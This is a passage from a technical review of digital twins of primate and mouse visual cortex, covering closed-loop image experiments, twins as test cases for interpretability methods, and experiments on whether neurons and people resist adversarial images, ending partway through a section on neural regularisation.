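To be useful against adversarial attacks, a twin must accurately predict how neurons respond to small changes in ordinary photographs, which excite most neurons only moderately. Its accuracy in this range is untested, and testing it requires a different closed-loop experiment, in which researchers slightly perturb natural images and measure the brain's responses.

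Driving a neuron also doesn't show that the twin computes its response in the same way as the brain. Ponce and colleagues drove IT neurons without any model of those neurons. A twin's success is more impressive, because the researchers commit to the image before seeing how the neuron responds to it. Ding and colleagues' control images provide somewhat more evidence about the mechanism, because they test which changes to an image affect a neuron's response.

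The image experiments above also don't show whether changing neural activity changes what an animal perceives. An animal's judgement about what it sees depends on many neurons together, and none of these experiments asked the animals to report anything. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) comes closer to testing perception, using small electric currents instead of images. It used a model of higher visual cortex to choose where to stimulate, then tested the model's predictions in monkeys. The predictions were associated with shifts in the monkeys' behavioural responses, including a bias along the targeted perceptual dimension. Other work, such as *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, has selected and synthesised images to activate regions of the human brain.

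Walker and colleagues ran the loop only once. They suggest that further passes could test images close to the MEI to determine more precisely what a neuron prefers and tolerates. Researchers could also retrain the twin on images for which it mispredicted the neurons' responses. They would need to keep ordinary images in the training set, though, or the twin might do badly on them, as Ren and Bashivan's refitted V4 readout did.

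## Can a twin test whether interpretability methods are right?

A researcher can study a network's units and come up with a neat but wrong explanation of what they do. Mineault and colleagues expect interpretability to help with safety by letting researchers audit a model for faults that ordinary testing misses and correct a fault by changing the parts that cause it. Neither works if the explanation is false, so researchers need test cases with known answers.

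A digital twin provides only some of the kinds of known answer against which an interpretability method could be checked. It still seems like a good test case, because researchers can inspect all of it and also measure the piece of brain it models.

### What it means to know the answer

With *full access* to a network, researchers can read every weight, record every unit and switch off any part. If someone claims that a unit detects vertical edges, researchers can run a million images through the network to see what else activates that unit. Every twin allows this, as does any other network whose weights researchers hold, including a language model. Full access only lets researchers check the consequences of a proposed explanation; it doesn't supply the right one.

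A *planted mechanism* comes with a known right explanation, because a designer chooses what the network will compute and sets its weights to do it. The designer then checks whether an interpretability method recovers the design. For example, a designer could build a network that reports whether a list contains more 3s than 5s by counting each digit and subtracting. A method passes if it finds the two counts and the subtraction, and fails if its explanation is that the network has memorised common lists, even if that explanation fits every example tried.

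Researchers can test an interpretability method by building a known mechanism into simulated neurons, as Ding and colleagues did when they tried their search for varied images that excite a neuron on simulated complex cells. They can't do this with a twin of real cortex, because its weights are fitted to recordings and nobody knows exactly what V1 computes.

Digital twins are unusual because they have an independent physical counterpart, which language models lack. A claim about a twin's predicted neuron is also a claim about a real cell, which has its own responses and connections whether or not the twin is accurate. To check the claim against the real cell, researchers must show stimuli to the animal or compare the twin with anatomical data that wasn't used to train it.

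### Describing neurons in words

*Letting the neural code speak* uses AI models to describe what neurons in macaque V1 and V4 respond to. Researchers had already used language models to label units inside AI systems, so the paper applies an AI interpretability method to a model of the brain.

The team ran 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, through the twins of both areas. For each neuron, they kept the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses. Most neurons had enough baseline activity for an image to suppress it, so for these the team also kept the 15 with the lowest.

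Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each photograph. It then read a neuron's 15 captions together and described what they had in common. The team used captions because such models compare many texts more reliably than many images. For one V4 neuron, Gemini described a prominent, high-contrast feature like an eye.

To test a description, the team had Gemini turn it into several prompts, made a picture from each with the image generator Imagen 4.0, and ran the pictures through the twin. Language models are poor at specifying exactly where a feature should appear, so the team also moved, rotated and resized each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. As a control, they did the same with random photographs.

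The table shows the share of neurons whose predicted response passed each threshold. Each threshold is a percentile of the neuron's own predicted responses to the ImageNet photographs.

| Area and threshold | Neurons tested | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
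| V1, above 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, below 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, below 1st percentile | 166 | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, below 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, below 1st percentile | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

Suppression in V1 is the exception. The team suggests that the images that leave a V1 neuron quiet are too varied for one description to cover. The exact angle and fineness of a set of stripes are also hard to specify in words.

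The V1 descriptions mostly mention edges, angles and contrast, as textbook accounts of V1 do. The team regards this match as a check on the method because they gave it no prior knowledge of V1. The check is weak, since Gemini's training text very likely included descriptions of V1 neurons.

The control may also make the descriptions look better than they are. The table scores each neuron by its best generated picture. By definition, a random photograph has a 5% chance of passing the 95th percentile, so if each neuron were tested with ten random photographs, 40% of neurons would pass by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40), even without moving or rotating the photographs. Only 8.8% passed in the control, so the team probably did not score random photographs by the best of several tries. The generated pictures' advantage is probably real, because they produced extreme predicted responses even before the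 team adjusted them, but it may be smaller than the table suggests.

The thresholds are also loose. The top five per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, whereas each description came from the top 15. The pictures for the eye-like neuron, for instance, did not fully reflect its tolerance for different background colours. The team also checked whether neurons with similar predicted responses received similar descriptions. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, well above chance but far from perfect. A description can therefore be good enough to produce a strong stimulus and still miss much of what distinguishes one neuron from another.

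### When the same twin selects and scores the images

The team used the same twin to choose the 15 photographs and to score the generated pictures, so the procedure can miss errors in the twin. Suppose a real V4 neuron responds to any dark disc, but the twin's borrowed core has a feature for animal eyes and the readout relies on it. The twin's top photographs will show eyes, Gemini will describe eyes, Imagen will draw eyes, and the twin will predict strong responses to the drawings. The results will be consistent at every step, but the description of the neuron will be wrong. Random photographs can't expose the error either, because the same twin scores them.

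The 96.1% therefore measures how well the descriptions capture the *twin's* preferences. This is a useful result about an interpretability method, and full access to the twin is enough to establish it, but it doesn't yet show how well the descriptions fit V4 itself.

The team discusses a related problem, the overlap in image data. The photographs come from ImageNet, the V4 core learned from ImageNet, and the training data for Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with it. The core and both models may therefore handle the same visual features well, whether or not those features matter to the monkey. The team proposes repeating the test with artworks or scientific images, and with twins whose cores learned from other data. A second twin with a different design could also score the pictures, which would catch errors specific to the first.

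The team left out the neurons that the twins predicted poorly, which makes sense because a description of a badly modelled neuron would be worthless. But only 52% of the recorded V4 neurons remained, so the 96.1% success rate means that the team has a successful description for only about half of the recorded neurons. The cut-off was also low, at a correlation of 0.4, so the twin accounts for as little as 16% of the variance in an included neuron's average response.

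The team did not show the generated pictures to monkeys, but they call doing so an essential next step. They take some confidence from earlier closed-loop experiments, in which images designed on similar twins drove real neurons, making it likely that many of the generated pictures would excite their neurons too. But a description also implies which features don't matter. To test that, researchers would need to show the animal pictures with the described feature and closely matched pictures without it.

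### Equal accuracy, different internals

An explanation can be correct about a twin and wrong about the brain, even if the twin predicts every response perfectly. Suppose one twin's core has a feature u for vertical edges and a feature v for horizontal edges, while another's has the features p = u + v and q = u − v. A neuron that responds only to vertical edges might have the readout 2u in the first twin and p + q in the second. Since p + q = 2u, both twins predict the same response.

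The two twins make identical predictions for this neuron, and for any other that combines the two kinds of edge, but only the first twin has a unit for vertical edges. Researchers who examined different twins would therefore find different features, and each would be right about their own network. No amount of recording from these neurons could show which set of features the brain uses, if it uses either.

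The eight mouse twins that Lima and colleagues compared show larger differences. The recordings came from three mice running freely in an arena. In each twin, a visual encoder condenses each video frame into 108 numbers, a recurrent network combines the numbers from five frames, and a readout predicts the neurons' activity. Only the encoder's design varied between twins. The team trained each twin three times, starting from different random weights.

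They then froze the models and fitted *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's features. A probe can undo the kind of mixing in the example above, so a difference in its accuracy reflects more than a relabelling of the features. The orientation probe had to identify which of eight angle ranges a striped pattern fell into, so chance was 0.125. The contrast and motion scores summarise accuracy across easy and hard stimuli, and chance was 0.5.

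| Encoder | Neural prediction | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| ResNet | 0.484 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.515 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.505 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 0.548 | 0.880 | 0.514 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
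| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.704 | 0.510 |

The two best predictors are nearly equal on neural prediction, contrast and motion, but differ greatly on orientation, the best-known property of V1 neurons. RegNet and AlexNet also have similar prediction scores (0.461 and 0.458) but different orientation scores (0.601 and 0.405). Training the same design on the same recordings can also produce different internal features. SqueezeNet's orientation score had a standard deviation of 0.091 between training runs, compared with 0.022 for the three-layer network.

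These scores do not show which twin is more like the mouse. A probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract information, so a network may contain information that the probe doesn't detect. Lima and colleagues also took the orientation features from the encoder but the contrast and motion features from the recurrent network, and the SqueezeNet twin may compute orientation at that later stage.

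A researcher who finds a circuit in one twin therefore can't assume that the mouse has the same circuit. Finding it in several twins with different designs would be stronger evidence that the mouse has it, though the twins could still share a mistake. All eight of these twins belong to one family, and none is a transformer.

### Studying a twin as a physiologist would

In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of Wang and colleagues' mouse model with recordings from the retina and V1 of real mice. They ran 88 sequences of drifting stripes, flowing dots and flowing line segments through the model and sampled 2,000 units at each of several stages. Then they applied the same analysis to the model and the recordings. The analysis maps the units, placing those with similar responses close together, and traces how the activity of the whole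 population changes during a stimulus.

The convolutional stage contained a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus. The retina has no comparable group. These units were near the edges of the feature maps, where a convolutional network has to fill in missing pixels around the image, a step known as *padding*. The group disappeared when only units from the centre were sampled.

This is a small success for interpretability. The researchers noticed something odd, proposed a cause and confirmed it with an analysis that full access to the model made easy. Their explanation applies only to the model, because a mouse's retina has no padding. Without the retinal recordings for comparison, someone might have mistaken these units for a discovery about mouse vision.

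The recurrent stage looked more like a brain. Different stimuli produced clearly different patterns of activity over time, and a classifier could tell the stimuli apart better here than at any other stage, but the patterns were simpler than those in the animals. In the readout stage, units fell into separate clusters, almost one per feature map, with little variation inside a cluster. Cells in the retina and cortex vary more, even within a type. The final predictions nonetheless formed a continuous range like that of real neurons, because each prediction mixes many feature maps.

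Bertram and colleagues conclude that such models may work more like other foundation models than like brains. They studied only one model with a limited set of stimuli, and some mismatch was to be expected because its convolutional stage was not designed to imitate a retina. But the model is one of the most accurate mouse twins available, and its internal stages were not brain-like despite its accurate output.

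### Anatomy as an outside check

Researchers can sometimes check claims about a twin without another experiment on the animal. The MICrONS dataset has both recordings and a wiring diagram. Its twin was trained without the electron microscope images, so they can be used to check it. For example, Wang and colleagues found that a neuron's feature weights partly predict its visual area and cell type.

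The readout positions passed a similar check. Neighbouring neurons in visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, so each area contains a map of the visual field, and the map reverses direction at the border between V1 and the next areas. Wang and colleagues plotted each neuron's fitted position against its place in the tissue and saw the map and the reversal. The model had learned these positions only from how the neurons responded to films.

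The most detailed check is *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, a pattern called *like-to-like* wiring. The team traced the axons (outgoing fibres) of 148 neurons and identified 4,811 recorded neurons that received connections from them.

Neurons that lie close together might connect simply because they have more chances to. The team therefore compared the connected neurons with neurons elsewhere in the same area and with near misses, which an axon had passed within five thousandths of a millimetre without forming a synapse. They used the twin to predict every neuron's responses to 250 new film clips and calculated how similar the responses were. Connected pairs were the most similar, followed by near misses and then the other neurons.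 The pattern held within V1, within the higher areas and in both directions between them.

The twin also let the team separate what a neuron responds to (its feature weights) from where in the scene it responds (its receptive field location). After the team accounted for how far an axon and its potential target ran side by side, similar feature weights still made a synapse more likely, while nearby receptive fields mostly did not. Similar feature weights also predicted connections better than similar orientation preferences did, so the twin captured something about neurons that the traditional measure missed.

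Images designed on the twin also passed an anatomical test. In their study of invariance, Ding, Tran and colleagues (a different Ding) compared 706 connected pairs of neurons in V1 with pairs that came close but did not connect. In connected pairs, the image that most excited one neuron was more like the image that most excited the other. The same was true of the varied images that also excited each neuron.

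These results are the best evidence so far that a twin's parameters describe real properties of neurons, but they are weaker evidence about the twin's internal computations. Ding, Fahey and colleagues repeated the main wiring analysis with recorded responses instead of the twin's predictions and found the same pattern, so that result doesn't depend on the twin's core. The comparison of features with locations does depend on the core, but it only requires features that distinguish neurons well, and the mouse need not compute the same features.

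Like-to-like wiring is also too common to identify a particular mechanism. Ding, Fahey and colleagues trained an ordinary recurrent network of 1,000 units to classify images, with no brain data, and it developed like-to-like wiring too. Cutting these connections harmed its accuracy more than cutting random connections of equal strength. The pattern therefore seems useful for recognising images, but a twin could match it and still get the circuit wrong. In the MICrONS data, the correlation between the similarity of two neurons' responses and the size of the synapse joining them was only 0.032, and all of the data comes from one mouse.

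### What cortex can decide about methods for AI

These studies used interpretability methods for AI models to learn about neurons or to examine twins. None used cortical evidence to accept or reject a method, or compared methods by how often their findings were confirmed in an animal.

*Feature visualisation* is the interpretability method that comes closest to having been tested with a twin. This standard technique computes an image that strongly activates a chosen unit in an artificial network, and Mineault and colleagues list it as the counterpart of the inception loops that neuroscientists use on twins. When Walker and colleagues showed mice the images they had designed, they were in a sense testing feature visualisations on real cells. Most of the images strongly activated their target cells. But as templates for predicting responses to photographs, they did worse than the traditional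 linear receptive field. The image that most strongly activates a unit may therefore be a poor summary of what the unit does.

A planted circuit can test the same weakness more directly. A designer could build a unit that responds to dogs in photographs, then add a second pathway that responds to stripes, but only in the unnatural images that feature visualisation tends to produce. Feature visualisation would then show stripes, and the designer would know this was misleading because the unit works as a dog detector on all ordinary photographs. A test in cortex can't be this clear, because nobody knows in advance what the neuron is for.

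An experiment on an animal also tests the twin and the interpretability method together. Suppose a method indicates that a neuron responds to corners, but the real neuron doesn't. Researchers can check whether the twin's version of the neuron responds to corners. If it doesn't, the method has failed, and they could have found this without an animal. If it does, the method was right about the network and the twin was wrong about the brain. A twin has no special advantage for testing whether a method explains the network it is applied to, because researchers can use any network that they have full access to or that has a planted mechanism.

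A twin could instead help test whether a method tends to find features that also exist outside the network. If researchers applied two methods to the same twin, and one method's claims held up in the animal much more often, that method would probably be less prone to picking up quirks of the network, such as padding. A planted circuit can't show this because it has no counterpart in the world.

Even this comparison would cover only some methods. Many of the most informative techniques for AI models change a network's internal activity. In *activation patching*, for example, researchers copy activity from one input into the network's processing of another to see which parts carry the information. Mineault and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have nothing as precise. They can stimulate selected cells with light or electrodes, but few laboratories do so, and a twin's internal units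 don't correspond to particular cells. In an animal, researchers can therefore mostly check claims about which images excite which neurons, and far less often claims about the steps between image and response.

A method that succeeded on cortex might still fail on a language model. Mineault and colleagues note that brains rely heavily on recurrent connections, which carry internal state from one moment to the next, and that transformers have no similar state. Artificial networks may also pack more features into each unit than brains do, which would make individual units harder to interpret.

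## Is visual cortex itself robust to adversarial images?

The case for copying the brain's visual representations depends on the brain resisting adversarial images, including ones designed to fool the brain itself. In monkeys tested with such images, individual sites in inferotemporal (IT) cortex were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. People have resisted them better than single sites have, but less well than most researchers expected.

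### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Any visual system will change its answer if the image changes enough, so a claim about robustness needs a measure of size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input for image classifiers, is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Researchers often scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of amounts to add to them, and two measures of its size are common:

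L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The L2 norm of a perturbation is the ordinary distance between the old image and the new one, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single number in the image. If a perturbation changes only two numbers, one by 0.03 and the other by −0.04, its L2 norm is 0.05 and its L∞ norm is 0.04.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1, so the L∞ norm is 1, the highest possible, but the L2 norm is about 1.73. Changing all 150,528 numbers by 2/255, or two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, gives an L∞ norm of about 0.008 but an L2 norm of about 3.04.

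Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, calculate that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and that no two images can be more than 388 apart. They estimate that people still recognise objects after random perturbations of up to 30, which change a typical pixel value by about 8% of its range. Attacks on networks can be much smaller. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) uses perturbations of at most 3/255 in L∞, which people can barely see and which have an L2 norm below 4.6 for an image of the same size.

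Random perturbations are a weak test, because a random change to an image of 150,528 pixel values is very unlikely to be the one a neuron is most sensitive to. In a white-box attack, researchers use full access to a network to calculate a nearly worst-case change. They can't do this with a brain, so they calculate the change on a model of the brain and then show the animal the changed image. If the model is imperfect, a more damaging change probably exists, so the measured sensitivity of a neuron is a lower bound on its worst-case sensitivity.

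### Comparing a neuron with a network unit

Guo, Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison between IT and artificial networks in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022). They gave both systems perturbations of the same L2 size. Because neurons' responses are measured in spikes per second and network units' responses in arbitrary units, they divided each change in response by the standard deviation of that neuron's or unit's responses to unaltered photographs. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the response as much as a typical difference between photographs would.

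Noise can also make a neuron look sensitive when it isn't. Suppose a perturbation has no effect on a neuron, but the neuron's spike count differs by chance between the altered and original versions of four photographs, by +3, −2, −4 and +3. The average size of the change is 3 spikes, all due to noise. A network unit gives the same response to the same image every time, so it has no such bias.

Guo and colleagues avoided this by predicting the direction of each change in advance, then counting a change as positive if it went the predicted way and negative if it went the other way. If the model had predicted an increase for all four photographs, the average would be (3 − 2 − 4 + 3)/4, or 0. Wrong predictions would make the neuron look less sensitive than it is, so the correction is biased towards finding the brain robust.

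This makes the comparison fair for average responses, but a brain has to act on single, noisy ones. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding neuron-like noise to networks makes them less vulnerable to attack but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. A comparison of people's decisions with a network's should therefore also include a network with similar noise.

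### Attacks on monkey IT

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tried to make face-selective neurons in two macaques respond to altered pictures of human faces as they would to monkey faces. In one method, they fitted a model to predict the responses of 22 neurons from a standard image classifier's features, then used it to design the alterations. They also tried blending in a real monkey face and using CycleGAN, a network that translates one kind of picture into another.

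To test the altered images, the team trained a classifier to tell human from monkey faces using the neurons' responses. It was right about 98% of the time on unaltered faces. At the largest perturbation, an L2 norm of about 43, it classified as monkeys 21% of the human faces altered with CycleGAN and 19% of those designed using the model of the neurons. Images designed to fool ordinary classifiers had no real effect on the neurons. The team could not interpret the results for monkey faces altered to be classified as human, because even plain blurring and noise often changed the classifier's answer.

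Yuan and colleagues tested behaviour in people rather than monkeys. Online participants saw each picture for at least a second and judged whether it showed a human or a monkey. They mistook up to 64% of the altered human faces for monkeys, but at most 14% of the faces that had been degraded without targeting a category. The team estimates that fooling people half the time took over 100 times as much change as fooling ordinary classifiers. However, it measured change as mean squared error, which is proportional to the square of the L2 norm. In L2 terms, the gap is roughly 11-fold to 19-fold, depending on the direction.

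These perturbations were easy to see. Guo and colleagues used much smaller ones, with L2 norms from 1 to 10, and recorded from 21 IT sites in one monkey. They designed the attacks using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fitted to those sites, showed the altered images to the monkey, and retrained the model on the responses. They repeated this over six days. At an L2 norm of 1, the attacks on the last day changed the real responses 2.7 times as much as those on the second day.

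The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. For the networks, the team used white-box attacks and kept the best of 100 attempts per unit. The attacks on the monkey had no such advantage, so better ones could only raise the sensitivity measured at the IT sites.

Small perturbations could also overturn a site's preferences. With perturbations averaging about 4 in L2 norm, images from a site's least preferred category excited it as much as images from its favourite. At a norm of 10, the altered images produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for images from the favourite category, though they usually didn't look like that category. All the recorded sites were vulnerable. A perturbation of size 1 measurably changed responses, yet people who saw the original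 and altered images one after the other could tell them apart only 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

One monkey and 21 sites are a small sample. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from three more monkeys, using a similar model and about ten sites at a time. In one experiment, altered photographs raised a chosen site's firing rate to an average of 514 spikes per second, above its natural range of 54 to 294, while the other six sites barely changed. The team judged the alterations nearly imperceptible by eye.

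They also chose arbitrary combinations of sites to excite together. The population's response moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction on average, about two and a half times as far as in unintended directions. The model predicted this effect but overestimated its size. Each photograph needed its own perturbation, since the model predicted that a fixed one would have no average effect across photographs. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues asked the monkeys what they saw.

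### Attacks on people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues designed perturbations to fool ten image classifiers at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blur of the retina. They flashed the altered images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, then covered them with a rapid series of patterns. Participants had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The perturbations had an L∞ norm of 32/255, large enough to notice but too small to make someone with time to look mistake what the picture showed.

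A perturbation might cause mistakes just by degrading the picture, so as a control the team flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its statistics but broke its alignment with the image. Most people were less accurate with the aligned version: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. The team also showed images that belonged to neither category, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and people chose the targeted category more often than chance.

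*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a brief-viewing experiment with the same numbers of participants, so it is probably the same data and not a replication. The paper reports that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points. Its other experiments used smaller perturbations, with L∞ norms from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked.

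In one of these experiments, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had perturbed one version towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". Participants then picked the more cat-like version, even if the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. With perturbations of size 2/255, they made the choice the networks predicted 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to design the images made the predicted choice 85% of the time. Across all perturbation sizes and three such experiments, people's average bias was roughly 3 to 7 percentage points.

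The bias is reliable but tiny, and the task was designed to reveal it. When participants only had to name the object in an altered photograph, they made few mistakes even at 16/255. People therefore seem to pick up some of the patterns that mislead networks, but give them little weight when the real object is clearly visible.

Researchers disagree about how much people and networks share. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate the labels that networks give to adversarial images, including ones that resemble television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. After controlling for these factors, it found agreement close to chance. Both papers test whether people can match a network's label, not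 whether a small perturbation changes what they see.

Images designed using adversarially trained networks had much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo recruited 119 people online and showed them each image for 200 milliseconds with no mask afterwards. Participants chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. When the perturbations had an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The researchers found almost no effect from perturbations of the same size made with an ordinary network, or from blending in part of a real photograph of the target category.

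Altering images can also help people recognise them. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used adversarially trained networks to strengthen the features of an image's true category. Changes with L2 norms of up to 20 made animals easier to recognise. Standard methods for improving contrast and lighting changed the images more but didn't help.

They then taught beginners to classify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples. They started with easier images and enhancements of up to 8 in the moth task, then gradually made the images harder and the enhancements weaker. On unaltered test images, the learners' scores above chance were 33% to 72% higher than those of people trained normally. For example, if normally trained learners scored 50% where guessing gives 25%, a gain of 40% would bring them to 60%. The training combined choosing images with enhancing them, so the gain doesn't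 show how much the enhancements contributed alone.

The same techniques could be misused. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of altering a politician's photograph to make them look less trustworthy. None of these experiments tested such judgements, but Veerabadran and colleagues point out that even a weak bias could matter if it were applied automatically to images that millions of people see.

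The table converts the main results to L2 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Where the original limit was on the L∞ norm, the table gives the largest L2 norm that the limit allows.

| Study | Subjects | L2 size | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 21 IT sites in one monkey | 1 to 10 | Least preferred images match favourites at about 4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Face-selective neurons in two monkeys | 21 to 43 | Up to 21% of altered human faces classified as monkeys |
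| Yuan and colleagues | People online | 21 to 43 | Up to 64% of altered human faces judged to be monkeys |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 389 to 396 people per experiment | At most 3 to 24 | Bias of 3 to 7 points in forced choices |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 119 people | Mainly up to 30 | Target category chosen 60% of the time at 30 |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 people | At most 49 | More mistakes when images appear briefly |

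### Are people robust even though their neurons are not?

A perturbation of about 4 can overturn an IT site's preferences, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo needed one of about 9 to make people choose the target category even 10% of the time. The comparison is rough, because one attack targeted a single site in a monkey and the other targeted a person's choice among nine categories, but it suggests that perception may be more stable than the individual neurons behind it. Guo and colleagues propose that the IT population as a whole, or an area that receives its signals, might correct the errors of individual neurons.

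Averaging is one way this could work. Suppose 100 neurons all respond to faces, and the brain detects a face from their average response. If the pixel changes that alter one neuron's response have nothing in common with those that alter the others', an attacker has to divide a fixed L2 budget among all 100. In a simple linear model, the average then moves only a tenth as far (1/√100) as a single neuron's response would if the attacker used the whole budget on it. A real face still excites all 100 neurons, so the average keeps its full response to faces, but faking that response requires a change to the image ten times larger.

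This protection disappears if one perturbation can disrupt the responses of many neurons together. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues changed activity at several sites at once, but IT contains roughly 10 million neurons, so their result is only weak evidence about the whole population. They suggest that many different patterns of IT activity may produce nearly the same perception, which would explain why their altered photographs looked almost unchanged.

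Longer viewing may also make people more robust, since feedback from later areas could correct early errors. Elsayed and colleagues found that their images fooled people who saw them briefly but generally not people with unlimited time. However, they note that people with more time might be just as vulnerable to other attacks that networks without feedback can't reveal. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that their perturbations worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which counts against the idea that a little more time is enough to protect people.

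Alternatively, people may be less robust than they appear, and researchers may only have lacked good enough attacks. Adversarial images affected people much more when researchers designed them with a better model. If Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had used only an ordinary network, they would have concluded that people were almost immune to changes with an L2 norm of 30. Yuan and colleagues did use an ordinary network, so they may have overestimated how much change it takes to fool people.

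But at an L2 norm of 30, people may not be making a mistake. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a norm above 20 is enough to paste a small target object into the picture. If a perturbation adds recognisable cat features to a dog, a person who answers "cat" may be describing the new picture correctly. Blending in part of a real cat photograph didn't work at this size, so the perturbations are unusually efficient, but they may still change what the picture shows.

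On current evidence, people are far more robust than ordinary networks. Their advantage over adversarially trained networks is much smaller, and that comparison matters more for the safety proposal. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that it typically took about twice the perturbation to cause as many errors in people as in a network of the same kind as the one used to generate the images. Even this may overstate people's advantage, because the attacks probably suited the related network better. These experiments didn't test the out-of-distribution half of the safety argument.

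The source of any extra robustness also matters. If it comes from the combined activity of IT neurons, a twin of a large enough population could reproduce it. If it comes from a later area correcting the errors, a twin of sensory cortex would not capture it. Whether training networks on cortical responses makes them more robust is a separate question.

### Recordings that could settle it

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to record from many IT neurons while the same monkey reports what it sees. For each photograph, they could design three perturbations of equal size: one to change a single neuron's response, one to change the category that a classifier decodes from the recorded population, and one to change the monkey's answer. They would repeat this at L2 norms from 1 to 30 and retrain the model on each day's results, as Guo and colleagues did.

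If small perturbations changed the responses of single neurons but not the population classifier's answer, the population would be correcting the errors. If they changed the classifier's answer but not the monkey's, the correction would probably happen later in the brain's processing. If smaller and smaller perturbations changed the monkey's answers as the model improved, primate vision would be less robust than researchers have assumed.

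Response timing would help test the role of feedback. Guo and colleagues counted spikes only from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appeared. Longer presentations would show whether neural responses disrupted by an adversarial image recover later. The task should also have a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the altered image. For example, monkeys could report which of two discs is larger, which experimenters can check by measuring them.

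The experiment also depends on how accurately the twin predicts responses to slightly altered photographs. Yuan and colleagues found that models fitted only to responses to unaltered images predicted responses to altered ones poorly. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compared models of human visual areas fitted to fMRI. Predictions from models with ordinary cores shifted a great deal even under the smallest perturbations tested, while predictions from models with adversarially trained cores were steadier. This sensitivity to perturbations distinguished the models better than their accuracy on ordinary images did, but it is still unknown how the same perturbations affect real human brain responses.

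## Does training a network to match cortical responses make it robust?

Image classifiers trained partly to match activity in visual cortex resist noise and attacks better than the same classifiers trained without this objective. But the gains are far smaller than those from adversarial training, and researchers have reproduced the gains from mouse V1 without using neural data.

Most of the evidence comes from *neural regularisation*. Researchers train a classifier in the usual way but add a penalty whenever its internal activity differs too much from activity in the brain:

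total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch

The task loss measures the classifier's mistakes, and λ sets how much the mismatch with the brain counts.

### Comparing a network with a brain

A network's units can't be matched one to one with neurons, so *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) compares which pairs of images produce similar activity in the network and in the neurons.

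Suppose two neurons respond to three images, firing 14 and 8 spikes for image A, 14 and 2 for B, and 2 and 5 for C. The first neuron averages 10 spikes and the second averages 5. Subtracting these averages leaves (4, 3) for A, (4, −3) for B and (−8, 0) for C.

The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. It is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For A and B it is

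(4 × 4 + 3 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 7/25 = 0.28

where 5 is the length of each list. Doing the same for every pair gives a similarity matrix:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.28 | −0.8 |
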